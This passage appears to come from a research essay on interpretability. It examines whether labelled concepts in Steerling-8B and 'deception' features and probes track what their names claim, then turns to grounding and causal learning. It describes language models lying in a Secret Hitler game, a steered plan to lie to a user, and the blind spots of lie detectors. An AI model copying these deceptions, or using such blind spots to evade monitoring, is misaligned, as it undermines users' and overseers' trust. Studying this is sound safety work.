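$$\frac{|\text{named}|+|\text{discovered}|}{|\text{named}|+|\text{discovered}|+|\text{residual}|}$$

The average for the final model was 87.6 percent. Because this figure combines named and discovered concepts, it does not give the share carried by the named ones. It also ignores whether contributions cancel. These invented examples all give the same word a score of 8:

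| | Named | Discovered | Residual | Combined share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named concepts contribute most | 4 | 3 | 1 | 87.5% |
| Discovered concepts contribute most | 1 | 6 | 1 | 87.5% |
| Concepts cancel out | 28 | −28 | 8 | 87.5% |
| Random directions in place of the named ones | −2 | 4 | 6 | 50% |

Removing the residual from the trained model gives better evidence. This had only a small effect on several benchmarks, so the model can evidently work mostly through its concepts. But this test also doesn't separate named concepts from discovered ones.

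### Concept leakage

A unit can match its name and still carry extra information, a problem called concept leakage. Guide Labs gives the example of a "sports" unit that also encodes gender. If the unit fired at 0.9 for women's matches and 0.7 for men's, its label would be right every time, but its strength would also indicate the players' gender. One unit can carry only a little extra information this way, but 32 active units together could carry much more.

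To limit leakage, Guide Labs replaced the model's own concept strengths with the labels part of the time during training. When it phased out this replacement early in the training of a smaller test model, the model performed just as well, but the match between concepts and names stalled at about 2.6 out of 5 instead of reaching 3.7. A model can therefore predict text equally well using concepts that fit their names much worse. For the released model, the company began by using the labels every time, reduced this to half the time by the midpoint of the main training run, and phased it out only in the final stage.

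The training also penalises overlap between named and discovered concepts. This penalty can reduce duplication between the two groups, but it would not stop a "sports" unit from encoding gender. Researchers could check for that by testing whether the unit's strength predicts the players' gender in sports reports that are otherwise identical.

### What exact contributions leave unproved

A post on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects that training a model to match labelled concepts could make it look interpretable without those concepts affecting its decisions. Guide Labs answers that the concepts are part of the calculation, so each one's contribution can be calculated exactly. This rules out one version of the objection, because changing a concept's strength in the final layer, with everything else unchanged, changes the output scores by exactly the calculated amount.

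But the contributions would add up whatever the concepts were, because the residual is defined as the part of the activation that the concepts leave out. In the last row of the table, random directions replace the named ones, and the score is still exactly 8 because the residual makes up the difference. An exact total is therefore not evidence that a concept has the right name.

The contributions also describe only the last step of the computation. Steerling has 32 ordinary layers before the concept layer, and they do most of the computation. If the model completed the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the concept layer might show that a concept for state capitals promoted "Austin", but it would not show whether the model had first identified the state as Texas. Guide Labs says that its guarantee does not make the whole model understandable.

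The company's own steering tests show that exact contributions do not guarantee that steering will activate a concept. After the main training run, the contributions were exact, the combined share was 85.1 percent and the names scored 3.73. Yet when the team added concepts' directions to earlier layers, roughly a third of the concepts never became active at any strength, a problem the team linked to less common concepts. Describing the concept in the prompt balanced relevance and quality better than steering did.

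Guide Labs then trained the model to respond to steering, which improved the results. Part of this training rewarded the model for making each concept promote words that are unusually common in text with that concept's label. For a "causation" concept, those words could well include "because". The training would then strengthen the concept's link to that word, whether or not the concept also tracked causes and effects.

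Guide Labs could test how much the reported scores depend on the names by training a small model on the same text with the labels shuffled between chunks. The contributions would still add up exactly. If the combined share also stayed near 88 percent, that figure would not be evidence that the named concepts do what their names suggest.

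## Deception labels tested on models that lie

A unit that detects stories about liars, as Steerling's "deception" concept might, could match its label but not activate when the model itself lies. Several teams have therefore checked how features and probes named after deception behave when a model is made to lie or lies on its own.

### Four things a "deception" feature could track

A feature with this label could track text about deception, false statements, instructions to lie, or the model's own intent to mislead someone. These often occur together. If a user tells a model to lie about a theft and the model does so, all four may be present, and the example can't show which one the feature tracks. These cases separate them:

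| Case | Text about deception | False statement | Instruction to lie | Intent to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model accurately summarises a news report about fraud. | yes | no | no | no |
| A model gives an outdated population figure that it has no reason to doubt. | no | yes | no | no |
| A user asks for a wrong answer to "What is the capital of France?" and the model replies "Paris". | no | no | yes | no |
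| A model with a sales target mentions a car's clean inspection but leaves out a later crash. | no | no | no | yes |

Each case has a single "yes", so a tester can tell any two meanings apart by comparing their cases. For example, a feature for false statements should fire on the population case and not on the car case, while a feature for intent should do the reverse. The car case is the hardest to produce reliably because nobody can directly observe what a model intends.

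### Features for secrecy, conflict and honesty

Templeton and colleagues found features in Claude 3 Sonnet that they named "treacherous turns", "biding time" and "secrecy". The texts that activated these features most strongly were about people and companies. The treacherous-turns feature fired on a complaint about internet platforms that win users over and then add advertisements, and the biding-time feature fired on stories of patient revenge. These texts support the names as descriptions of what a text is about, but they don't show that the features become active when Claude itself plans to betray someone.

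Steering gave some evidence that the secrecy feature influences what Claude writes. When the team set the feature to five times its highest observed strength, Claude's written reasoning contained a plan to lie to the user and keep a secret. Since the feature never reaches that strength naturally, the experiment does not show whether it contributes to ordinary lies.

The team also examined a false statement that Claude made without steering. When they asked it to forget a word, it claimed to have forgotten it, although a model of this kind can't do that. A feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before the reply. When the team raised this feature to twice its maximum, Claude revealed the word and said that it could not forget things. Raising a feature for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer.

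Claude's original reply was false but may not have been a lie. The model may have treated the request as a game, or given the expected answer without using the information it had about its own memory. Templeton and colleagues warned against inferring too much from such features, because knowing about lies, being able to lie and lying are different. They thought it more useful to ask when the features activate.

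### A game that rewards lying

DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, studied features while models lied in an adapted version of Secret Hitler, a party game in which players have secret allegiances. The model plays the Fascist Leader, who wins immediately if elected president. The researchers wrote the first five rounds, and the model joins in the sixth, when it is the candidate and two players ask which side it is on. The rules forbid lying in speeches, but nobody enforces them. The prompt tells the model its real role, so if it claims to be a Liberal, the researchers know that the claim is false and that the model had the correct information.

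All 38 models lied at least once, but not all lied regularly. Grok 3 lied in 2 of 10 trials, and some models had only two trials. All six models tested on a version about snails and slugs instead of fascists and liberals also lied at least once. The team prompted the models to play "ruthlessly" to win, and acknowledges that the results are therefore not evidence about spontaneous deception.

The team then checked features from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. Features labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" stayed inactive in most of the lies. Only a feature for secrecy in interactions activated reliably.

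This is evidence against using those labels to detect lying. It is weaker evidence against them as names for text about deception, because a player who falsely claims to be a Liberal talks about trust and open government, not deceit. A feature that activates on stories about betrayal could reasonably not activate during such a speech.

The team used a tool from Goodfire, an interpretability company, to steer more than 100 hand-picked features in Llama 3.3 70B. The model still lied about which side it was on when the team turned the deception features all the way down, or when they turned up the one for tactical deception. Similar adjustments to a feature for bananas did stop the model from mentioning bananas.

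There were a few exceptions. Suppressing three features together sometimes prevented the lie, but made the text much less coherent. Maximising a feature for linking words in formal declarations produced guilty confessions, and maximising one for people falling for tricks made the model lie when it otherwise would not. With so many features and so few trials, some of these effects may be due to chance.

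The labels could be wrong, or the model could have another way to produce the same lie, just as one component can compensate when researchers ablate another. In this game, a model can produce the lie just by following the instruction to win.

DeLeeuw and colleagues got a clearer result on 149 insider-trading prompts, where they ignored the labels and compared overall activation patterns. The patterns separated responses in which a Llama model made the illegal trade from those in which it refused. But the features that differed most had labels such as "Securities market regulation" and "Trade execution code patterns". These features may track whether the response is about carrying out a trade, which a model can do without deceiving anyone.

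### Instructions to answer falsely

Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, studied a simpler kind of falsehood. They gave models statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" and asked for a verdict of "True" or "False". One prompt described the model as honest and asked for correct verdicts. Another described it as dishonest and asked for incorrect ones, and a neutral prompt did neither. These are the shares of correct verdicts on simple affirmative statements:

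| Model | Honest prompt | Dishonest prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.1% | 10.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 97.9% | 15.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.5% | 60.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 96.1% | 92.2% |

The paper describes all its models as readily following the dishonest instruction, but Mistral 7B mostly ignored it. Labelling responses by their prompts would mark Mistral's verdicts under that instruction as deceptive, even though 92 percent of them were true.

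The team examined the SAE features of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, which complied most often. The honest and neutral prompts activated similar features, while the dishonest prompt activated noticeably different ones. For statements about cities, Llama's features diverged most sharply around layers 10 to 15.

The dishonest prompt contains the words "dishonest", "deceptive" and "incorrectly", so features for those words would produce the same result, as would features for reversing an answer. A useful control would be to have the user ask the model to write "True" for false statements and "False" for true ones. This openly agreed code would reverse the verdicts without misleading anyone. If the same features changed, they would probably be tracking the reversal rather than deception.

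Long and colleagues also trained probes that predicted the model's verdict under all three prompts. Such a probe can succeed without detecting lying, because when a model nearly always gives the opposite of the true answer, the probe can predict the verdict from the planned answer or by reversing the true answer.

### Lies that nobody asked for

A detector for real conversations has to recognise when a model deceives without being told to. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) reports that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on models instructed to be honest or deceptive, then tested the probes in scenarios where a model deceived without such an instruction, including one about insider trading.

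*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) uses similar training data. It prompts Gemma 2 9B to pretend to be either an honest person or a deceptive one, and follows both prompts with the same statement, such as one about the blue whale, so a probe can't separate the two cases by whether the statement is true. The paper concludes that its probes detect intent rather than content. But the prompts also differ in their instructions and in the character the model is supposed to play, and the probe could have learned either of these differences.

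Other probes learn from very different examples. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tests eight earlier probes on models that play characters who contradict the facts. One probe was trained on 129,776 responses, each followed by the question "Did you lie?" Another was trained on a single pair of answers, "yes" and "no", to the question "Are you a helpful AI?" The paper notes that some developers present a probe as a deception detector when its training data effectively teach it to detect lies. Such a probe could miss the car seller, who misleads the buyer without stating anything false.

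Success on instructed deception may not carry over. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), a detector for Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.98 overall, where 1 is perfect and guessing gives 0.5. When the researchers separated the two kinds of deception, their detectors scored 0.90 to 1.00 on instructed deception but only 0.53 to 0.72 on spontaneous deception. An overall score can hide such a gap. If nine in ten deceptive responses are instructed, and a detector scores 1.00 on those and 0.60 on the rest, its overall score is

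$$0.9\times1.00+0.1\times0.60=0.96$$

Some of the apparent failures may be labelling errors, because several of the spontaneous responses disclosed the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful ones did.

Luikham got better results on Llama 3.1 70B. Each scenario gave the model a fact and a question about it. In the instructed version, the prompt told the model to answer honestly, make something up or leave something out. In the spontaneous version, it only gave the model a reason to deceive. These are the best results for probes that read the model's responses, as averages of the accuracy on honest and on deceptive ones:

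| Probe trained on | Instructed deception | Spontaneous deception |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed deception | 100% | 89.3% |
| Spontaneous deception | 98.0% | 93.4% |

The directions for instructed and spontaneous deception had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrications and 0.44 for omissions, compared with about 0.01 by chance. The two kinds of deception therefore have something in common inside this model, and it can't just be an instruction to lie, because the spontaneous prompts contained none.

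The probes may not be detecting intent, though. A probe for spontaneous deception was right only 53 percent of the time at the last token of the prompt, just before the response began. The successful probes read the response itself, where they could detect invented details or gaps in the answer. A researcher could test this by having the model read the same responses as quotations from someone else. If the probe still fired, it would be tracking misleading text and not the model's own intent.

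Even with 93.4 percent accuracy, the probe would raise many false alarms if deception were rare. If it misclassified 6.6 percent of both honest and deceptive responses, and 1 response in 1,000 were deceptive, only about 1 alarm in 72 would be correct.

In Luikham's steering experiments, the directions that changed the model's behaviour most came from the last token of the prompt, where the probe for spontaneous deception had detected almost nothing. Subtracting the direction for instructed fabrication made 96.6 percent of fabricated responses honest, compared with 86.2 percent for the spontaneous one and an average of 35 percent for random directions.

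Luikham derived the directions from examples of deception and steered 14 layers at once. This may explain why the directions worked when DeLeeuw and colleagues' individual features did not.

### Deception features and claims of consciousness

In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) used deception labels to judge whether a model's statements about itself were sincere. They prompted Llama 3.3 70B to keep focusing on its own focus, then asked whether it was conscious in that moment. In each trial, they suppressed or amplified two to four features with labels related to deception or role-play. The model said it was conscious in 96 percent of the 50 trials with the features suppressed and 16 percent of the 50 with them amplified.

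They argue that if the claims of consciousness were an act, amplifying the deception and role-play features should produce more of them. It produced fewer, so the model may be role-playing when it *denies* being conscious. They do not claim that the model is conscious.

The argument works only if the labels are right, so the team tested the features on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The model answered 44 percent of the questions truthfully with the features suppressed and 20 percent with the features amplified, and suppression did better in 28 of 29 categories. The features clearly affect accuracy, but the team reports no score for the model without steering, so the gap may come entirely from amplification making the answers worse. The grading model also had to mark every answer as either "truthful" or "deceptive", so it could count an honest mistake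 or a garbled reply as deception.

One of the six features that Berg and colleagues show individually is labelled "Tactical deception and misdirection methods". DeLeeuw and colleagues steered a feature with the same label in the same model, and the model lied about its role in the game at both the lowest and the highest setting. If the model can still lie while this feature is suppressed, suppressing it gives little evidence that a claim of consciousness is honest.

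The steering results have several other possible explanations. One is that suppressing the features might weaken a trained denial without making the model more honest. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) argues that training shapes what models report about consciousness more than any underlying state does. Berg and colleagues checked whether steering weakened trained restrictions in general. They found little difference between suppression and amplification for violent, sexual or self-harm content, though the toxicity rating was 1.00 out of 5 with the features suppressed and 2.05 with them amplified. They accept that they can't rule out a more specific effect on the denials.

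They also suggest that the model might imitate human descriptions of experience without representing this as role-play, in which case suppressing role-play features would not stop it. The wording of the prompt could encourage this. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026), models changed their reports of how unpleasant a task was when a tool's description promised relief, although the task's state stayed the same. Berg and colleagues' controls count against the simplest version of this explanation, because steering produced no claims of consciousness after a prompt to generate ideas about consciousness. But that prompt did not ask for the same sustained attention to the present moment.

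The amplified answers suggest another explanation, which is that features for text about deception may add talk of illusion and fabrication, and this reads as a denial in an answer about consciousness. In one answer, the model called itself a machine "designed to maintain the illusion of awareness", and in another it called its words "a fabrication of awareness".

Researchers could help test these explanations by keeping the same prompt and steering but asking the model questions with known answers, such as whether it has a body or grew up in Moscow. If suppressing the features makes the model answer "yes" to these questions too, the steering is not making it more honest.

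### What the model believed and intended

To test a deception detector, researchers need examples they can confidently call deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack such examples of strategic deception, in which a model systematically tries to cause a false belief to achieve a goal. Identifying strategic deception requires knowing what the model believed and what it was trying to do.

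A misleading answer may be only a learned response. A dog that whines at the door when it wants to play may make its owner think it needs the toilet, but it may have learned only that whining gets it into the garden. Similarly, a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users called Alice need not be trying to make Alice believe anything.

The model may also be writing fiction. In one example from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, Gemini 2.5 Pro played a Secret Service agent hiding a possible security breach from the US president. It assured him that the documents were safe, but described its rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist might. The answer would count as dishonest under MASK, although the model may not have been trying to fool anyone. The same objection applies to the lies in the Secret Agenda game.

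A prompt can change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, then found it very difficult to make the model abandon that identity, whereas a simple request to stop role-playing almost always ended the MASK roles. If Gemini had come to believe the prompt, "I am Qwen" was a mistake rather than a lie.

Researchers could look for statements that the model knows to be false. These are easier to elicit than strategic deception, but researchers would still have to establish what the model believes. They could also rely on written reasoning that contains a plan to deceive, which is good evidence in current models. But a detector tested only on such cases might recognise the written plan and miss deception that the model doesn't write down. The same questions about motive apply to models with planted objectives, even though researchers know how those models were trained.

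The 2026 work addresses parts of this problem. Luikham's spontaneous scenarios remove the instruction to lie, and *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* tests probes on role-play directly. But GPT-4.1 mini assigned Luikham's labels for spontaneous deception by judging the content of the responses. On a sample of 120, a human rater agreed with it about fabrication 85 percent of the time and about omission 82 percent. This is reasonable agreement about which responses were misleading, but neither judge could see whether the model meant to mislead.

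Smith and colleagues recommend changing the scenario to see what the behaviour depends on. In the car example, a researcher could vary only whether the buyer has already read the crash report. A model that leaves out the crash to mislead the buyer has little reason to do so once the buyer knows about it, whereas a model that has only learned to write cheerful advertisements would probably leave it out both times. If the omission disappears when the buyer already knows, the original response is a much better test case for a "deception" feature.

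## Whether text can ground abstract concepts

Suppose a "deception" feature fired exactly when a model tried to mislead someone. A sceptic could still object that a model trained on text has learned which words accompany "deception", not what deception is. This objection concerns grounding, which is whatever connects an internal state to the thing it is about, beyond its connections to other internal states.

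### Symbols defined by other symbols

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asks whether anyone could learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each entry explains some characters with other characters, so the reader goes from entry to entry without finding out what any character refers to. An adult who speaks another language might manage it, as cryptologists do with ancient scripts, by drawing on that language and on knowledge of the world. Someone learning Chinese as a first language has neither, and Harnad argues that a program that only manipulates symbols is in the same position.

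His remedy is to ground a few elementary symbols in perception. A learned detector identifies horses by the features that distinguish them from other animals, and the name "horse" attaches to that category. Definitions can then combine grounded symbols into new ones. On this account, an abstract concept needs no detector of its own, but the chain of definitions behind it has to end in perception. For example, "deception" might be defined using "say", "believe" and "false", each of which would also need grounding.

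Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, apply a similar argument to language models. They define meaning as the relation between an expression and the speaker's communicative intent, which concerns something outside language. Text contains only the expressions, so they conclude that a model trained on text alone can't learn meaning. They imagine a highly intelligent octopus that taps a cable between two people stranded on separate islands and learns to predict their messages. It then cuts the cable and replies in place of one of them. It can manage small talk, but when the other person asks how to fight off a bear with some sticks, it can't help because it has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" with actual bears and sticks.

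The prediction about behaviour has not held up. When Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the bear question in 2019, the output was "You're not going to get away with this!" By 2023, Coelho Mollo and Millière noted in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that language models often gave plausible answers to such questions, so they assume an octopus whose replies never reveal that it is an octopus. Even that octopus could not pick a coconut out of a row of objects, so what its words refer to is still an open question.

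Bender and Koller argue that a model trained on Java programs, without seeing any program run, can't learn what the programs do. But they accept that public code includes unit tests, which pair inputs with expected outputs, and that a learner able to recognise these tests could learn some of Java's meaning. They count this as partial grounding. Ordinary text contains similar pairings for abstract concepts. For example, a story that reports what a seller knew about a car, and then what she told the buyer, pairs a statement with the intent behind it.

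### Meaning as a role among other concepts

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reply that Bender and Koller assume, without showing, that reference is the key to meaning. "Justice" has no object to point at, and "perpetual motion machine" can't have one. Even a postage stamp has no essential physical property, since it could be made of glass or exist only online. Its role makes it a stamp: someone pays for it and attaches it to a letter to have the letter delivered. Similarly, $f=ma$ relates force, mass and acceleration without defining any of them separately, and people can understand it without knowing what a force ultimately is.

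On this view, called conceptual role theory, text is a sensible place to learn meanings because people's use of concepts produced it. Piantadosi and Hill compare learning meanings from text to working out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements. They add that nobody can tell from a model's training data or architecture which meanings it has, so researchers have to examine how its internal states relate to one another.

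That suggests a test for feature labels. A "deception" feature should interact correctly with the model's representations of belief and knowledge. For example, it should activate less strongly if a story adds that the buyer already knew about the car's crash. The Dallas experiment tested a simpler role, in which the "Texas" features combined with a request for a capital to produce "Austin".

Much of the evidence that Piantadosi and Hill cite is weaker than this, because it shows only that distances between a model's word vectors match human judgements of similarity. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that conceptual role theories have traditionally also required sensitivity to inference and to how concepts combine. "Lie" and "truth" could have similar vectors because they appear in similar sentences, even though they support opposite conclusions.

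Conceptual role theories work best for logical words, since the rules for using "and" seem to be all there is to its meaning. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that even "and" means nothing when a language model produces it. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that conceptual role may be enough to give logical words meaning, but not most other words. Indefinitely many networks of concepts are internally coherent, so something outside the network has to explain why a model has one that fits our world.

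Researchers are divided too. In a 2022 survey cited in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half of the language processing researchers surveyed agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

### Colour and space

The best evidence that text reflects the structure of the world comes from studies of colour and space, several of which Coelho Mollo and Millière describe. Abdou and colleagues found that language models' representations of colour words were arranged much like CIELAB, a colour space designed to match perceived differences. When Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3 a few colour names with their numerical codes, it produced good codes for other names. It also learned directions in small grid worlds drawn with text characters, and still did so when they rotated the worlds. Liétard and colleagues predicted the coordinates of cities and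 countries from models' representations more accurately than chance, and the predictions were better for larger models.

A matching structure does not determine what the words refer to. Suppose red, yellow, green and blue sit at the corners of a square, in that order, and a learner knows only the distances between them. Of the 24 ways to assign the four names to the corners, 8 preserve every distance (four rotations and their mirror images), so the learner can't work out from the distances alone which corner is red. Labels for two neighbouring corners would be enough, and Patel and Pavlick's examples supplied this kind of information. Real colour space is also less symmetrical than a square, which rules out some of the wrong assignments.

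These results may not carry over to deception or causation. Researchers can compare a model's colour words with an independent map based on human perception, but no such map exists for deception. The nearest substitute is people's judgements about cases, which are less independent because people learn much of what they know about deception through language. Text evidently carries a good deal of information about colour, a domain that seems purely perceptual. That removes one reason for pessimism, but it is not evidence that a model has the right structure for an abstract domain.

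### What makes a state about something

Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five things that researchers call grounding. Only one of them, referential grounding, connects a representation to the world. The other four connect one representation to another, such as a word to an image, to other words or to an entry in a database.

They illustrate the difference with an imaginary device that records everything its wearers see, hear and do from birth. A model trained to predict the recordings would link the word "dog" to many sights and sounds, but it would still have only records that people had produced, as a language model does. Adding pictures to a model's training therefore does not guarantee reference.

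Causal theories of content start from information. Smoke, for example, carries information about fire because fire causes smoke. But information of this kind is everywhere, and *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) notes that it is always true, whereas a representation can be false. The philosopher Fred Dretske therefore required more than information for representation. According to *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026), he required a state that plays a content-bearing role in a system's processing.

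Function-based theories, such as Ruth Millikan's, also consider a state's history, and hold that it represents whatever selection or learning has given it the function of tracking. In Coelho Mollo and Millière's example, certain neurons in the visual cortex have the function of detecting edges because natural selection favoured them for doing so. If one of these neurons fires when there is no edge, it misrepresents the scene.

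### The disjunction problem

Suppose a feature fires on both real lies and fiction about lies. If a state means whatever reliably makes it fire, this feature means "a lie or fiction about a lie", and it is correct in both cases. That definition gives us no reason to say instead that the feature means "lie" and misfires on fiction. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because a description joined by "or" can turn every apparent error into a success.

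*Use and usability* (2026) discusses a similar case from neuroscience, in which a brain area responds both to faces and to objects that look like faces. Neither response is an error in itself. If we assume that the area's task is to find faces, because faces matter more to the animal, we can call its response to a face-like object a misrepresentation.

Dretske proposed that a state's content depends on what made it fire while the system was learning, so that later firings on anything else are errors. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* identifies this step as a difficulty for his account. The step helps little with language models, because their training text contains both lies and fiction about lies, usually without marking which is which.

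A function-based theory gives a more useful answer. During pretraining, a feature's function is to help predict the next token. When a character in a novel lies, the model can predict the text better if it represents that the character's words are false and that someone else believes them. The same information helps it predict a court report about fraud. The feature's content would then be something like "someone in this text is misleading someone", and firing on fiction would be correct.

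| What fixes the content | What the feature means | Is firing on fiction an error? |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever makes it fire | A lie, or fiction about a lie | No |
| Whatever made it fire during training | The same, because the training text has both | No |
| What it helped the model predict | Someone in the text is misleading someone | No |
| Later training in which the model used it to avoid lying | The model's own reply is misleading | Yes |

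The last row requires training that treats the model's own lies differently from lies in stories. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that reinforcement learning from human feedback can do this. People rank a model's answers, partly for truthfulness, and further training makes the higher-ranked kinds of answer more likely. They conclude that the model acquires the function of producing true statements, so a false one fails by a standard outside language.

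The disjunction problem recurs here, though, because people can reward only what looks true to them. Training may give a state the function of tracking either "true" or "convincing to a rater", and these differ when a model deceives its raters. The function also belongs at first to the whole model, so a researcher would still have to show that a particular feature helps carry it out.

Coelho Mollo and Millière rely on testimony for the causal side of reference. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can talk about it because their words trace back, through other speakers, to people who have. A language model could be one more link in that chain. *Agentic Large Language Models* attributes a similar argument to Mandelkern and Linzen, with the Andromeda galaxy as an example. If this is right, a model's word "deception" can refer to deception even if none of its features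 tracks deception well, just as a person can use the word "uranium" without being able to recognise any. The word's inherited reference is therefore not evidence that a feature labelled "deception" is labelled correctly.

### Harding's three criteria

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) sets aside the grounding problem and asks what it takes for activations to represent a property of an input, relative to a task. Harding proposes three criteria, each with a test.

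The information criterion is that the activations $h$ carry information about the property $Z$. A probe can establish this, because its average error on new data sets a lower limit on the information:

$$I(Z;h)\;\ge\;H(Z)-\mathcal{L}_{\text{probe}}$$

Here $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about the property before anyone looks at the activations, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{probe}}$ is the probe's average cross-entropy loss. An evenly balanced yes-or-no property has an uncertainty of 1 bit, so if a probe's loss is 0.3 bits, the activations carry at least 0.7 bits of information about the property.

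The use criterion is that the model uses this information to do the task. To test it, a researcher edits the activation so that the property is harder to read in every way later layers might plausibly read it, while the readings of other properties stay about the same. The output should then get worse in the expected way. Suppose a model gives "is" a probability of 99 percent and "are" 1 percent after "the man with the children". Removing the information about grammatical number should bring both closer to 50 percent. If the model switched to "was" instead, the edit would have damaged something else.

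The misrepresentation criterion requires that the activations can get the property wrong. If a model classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, a researcher might suspect that its activations represent "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, the researcher can shift the activation toward "noun", again leaving other properties unchanged, and see whether the model then classifies the sentence as grammatical.

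Common methods fall short of these tests. Copying an activation from another input assumes that the model represented that input correctly. Repeatedly removing the directions that linear probes find may leave information that a non-linear computation could use, and may also remove information about other properties. Harding suggests editing activations while penalizing any change in the predictions of probes for those other properties.

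A small network can meet all three criteria. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) considers one that checks whether two pairs of items match in the same way, for example whether both pairs of faces show the same expression or both show different ones. One internal variable tracks whether the second pair is the same, and the network uses it to get the answer. When the variable has the wrong value, this helps to explain the wrong output. Experiments on language models have come less close:

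| Experiment | Information | Use | Misrepresentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network comparing two pairs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt | On the prompts tried | Largely, since swapping in "California" gave "Sacramento" | Not tested on a natural error |
| Ding and Zhang's causal direction | Yes | In part, since deleting it changed predictions but steering hardly changed accuracy | Not shown |

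Even when the model gave the wrong answer, Ding and Zhang's probe could usually decode the right one from its activations. In those cases, the model seems to have represented the causal relation correctly and probably went wrong later, when it turned that representation into "Yes" or "No".

Not everyone accepts the criteria. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that tying representation to a task makes the claims less general, and drops the misrepresentation criterion. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* considers that criterion redundant for beliefs, but adds coherence and uniformity, which roughly require that beliefs fit together logically and that the model represents them the same way across subjects. Both requirements would also be sensible for a "truth" or "deception" feature.

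Harding also accepts that the tests may not solve the disjunction problem. If two properties are so closely correlated that no edit changes one without the other, there may be no fact of the matter about which of them the activations represent.

### The same data from opposite causes

Causation is a hard case for learning from text because the same observations can come from different causes. Suppose there are two lamps, X and Y, and we write 1 for on and 0 for off. In one machine, X causes Y: X is on half the time, and Y matches it 90 percent of the time. In another machine, Y causes X: Y is on half the time, and X matches it 90 percent of the time. Both machines produce the same records:

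| | Y = 1 | Y = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| X = 1 | 45% | 5% |
| X = 0 | 5% | 45% |

Anyone who sees that X is on should expect Y to be on with a probability of 0.9, whichever machine it is. The machines differ only when someone reaches in and switches X on, which causal theorists write as $do(X=1)$:

| | X causes Y | Y causes X |
|---|---|---|
| $P(Y=1 \mid X=1)$, after seeing X on | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| $P(Y=1 \mid do(X=1))$, after switching X on | 0.9 | 0.5 |

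In the second machine, switching X on by hand overrides Y's influence on X, so we learn nothing about Y. Collecting more passive records would not show which machine we have, because both would produce the same table. In special cases, we can infer the causal direction from observations, but only with further assumptions about how causes behave.

A model can learn which way causation runs from text that reports experiments, though not from correlations alone. Suppose a page says that someone switched X on ten times and that Y came on nine times. If X causes Y to come on 90% of the time, the probability of that result is $10\times0.9^9\times0.1\approx0.39$. If Y causes X, switching X on doesn't affect Y, and the probability is $10\times0.5^{10}\approx0.01$, assuming Y is on half the time. The report therefore favours X causing Y by about 40 to 1, even for a reader who has never run such an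 experiment.

The reader needs to know that "switched on" describes an intervention and "was on" does not. Bender and Koller set the same requirement for a learner who finds unit tests in Java code. Text contains many clues to this distinction, because people describe what they did differently from what they noticed, but writers also present correlations as causes.

### Learning to experiment from other people's experiments

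*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a learner can acquire a method for finding causes just by imitating others. Each problem had five variables, A to E, with a new set of causal links. An expert program first intervened on every variable to see what changed, then chose the best intervention for raising a target variable. The learner was a neural network trained only to copy the expert's actions.

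In the training examples, D never influenced E, even indirectly, although the two could be correlated. In the test problems, the strongest influence on E came through D, and the learner now had to choose its own interventions and use the results to raise E. It earned close to the maximum reward, and its choices matched the expert's method better than they matched four simpler rules, two of them based on correlations. In a version with ten variables, it also learned to experiment only on the ones marked as relevant, even when that combination had never appeared in training.

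The same paper reports that Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, could apply such strategies to new problems. It was trained only to predict text, but its prompt contained examples of experiments with explanations and reasoning.

So passive training does not prevent a model from learning how to investigate causes. But the imitation learner still had to intervene during the test, and follow-up experiments showed that observing was not enough. It also learned from clean demonstrations that labelled every action as an action, while ordinary text is much messier. The experiments show that the model learned a skill, but Lampinen and colleagues did not look for an internal feature that stood for causation.

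A model could also give correct causal answers by repeating what people have written. Lampinen and colleagues cite Willig and colleagues' argument that language models recite causal knowledge from their data and should not be expected to generalise from it. The links from D to E count against this as a general limit on passive learning, since no training example contained one. But they don't show whether a language model is reciting or generalising when it says that smoking causes cancer. Models that run programs or use tools during later training also receive the results of their own interventions, so the limits on passive learning apply most directly to pretraining.

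### What a causation feature would have to do

The two lamps suggest a demanding test for a feature that supposedly represents causal direction. A model is told either "lamp X controls lamp Y" or "lamp Y controls lamp X", with the same figures for how often the lamps are on or off together. It is then asked what to expect of Y after someone sees that X is on, and after someone switches X on by hand. Both descriptions contain the word "controls", so a feature for causal wording would activate on both.

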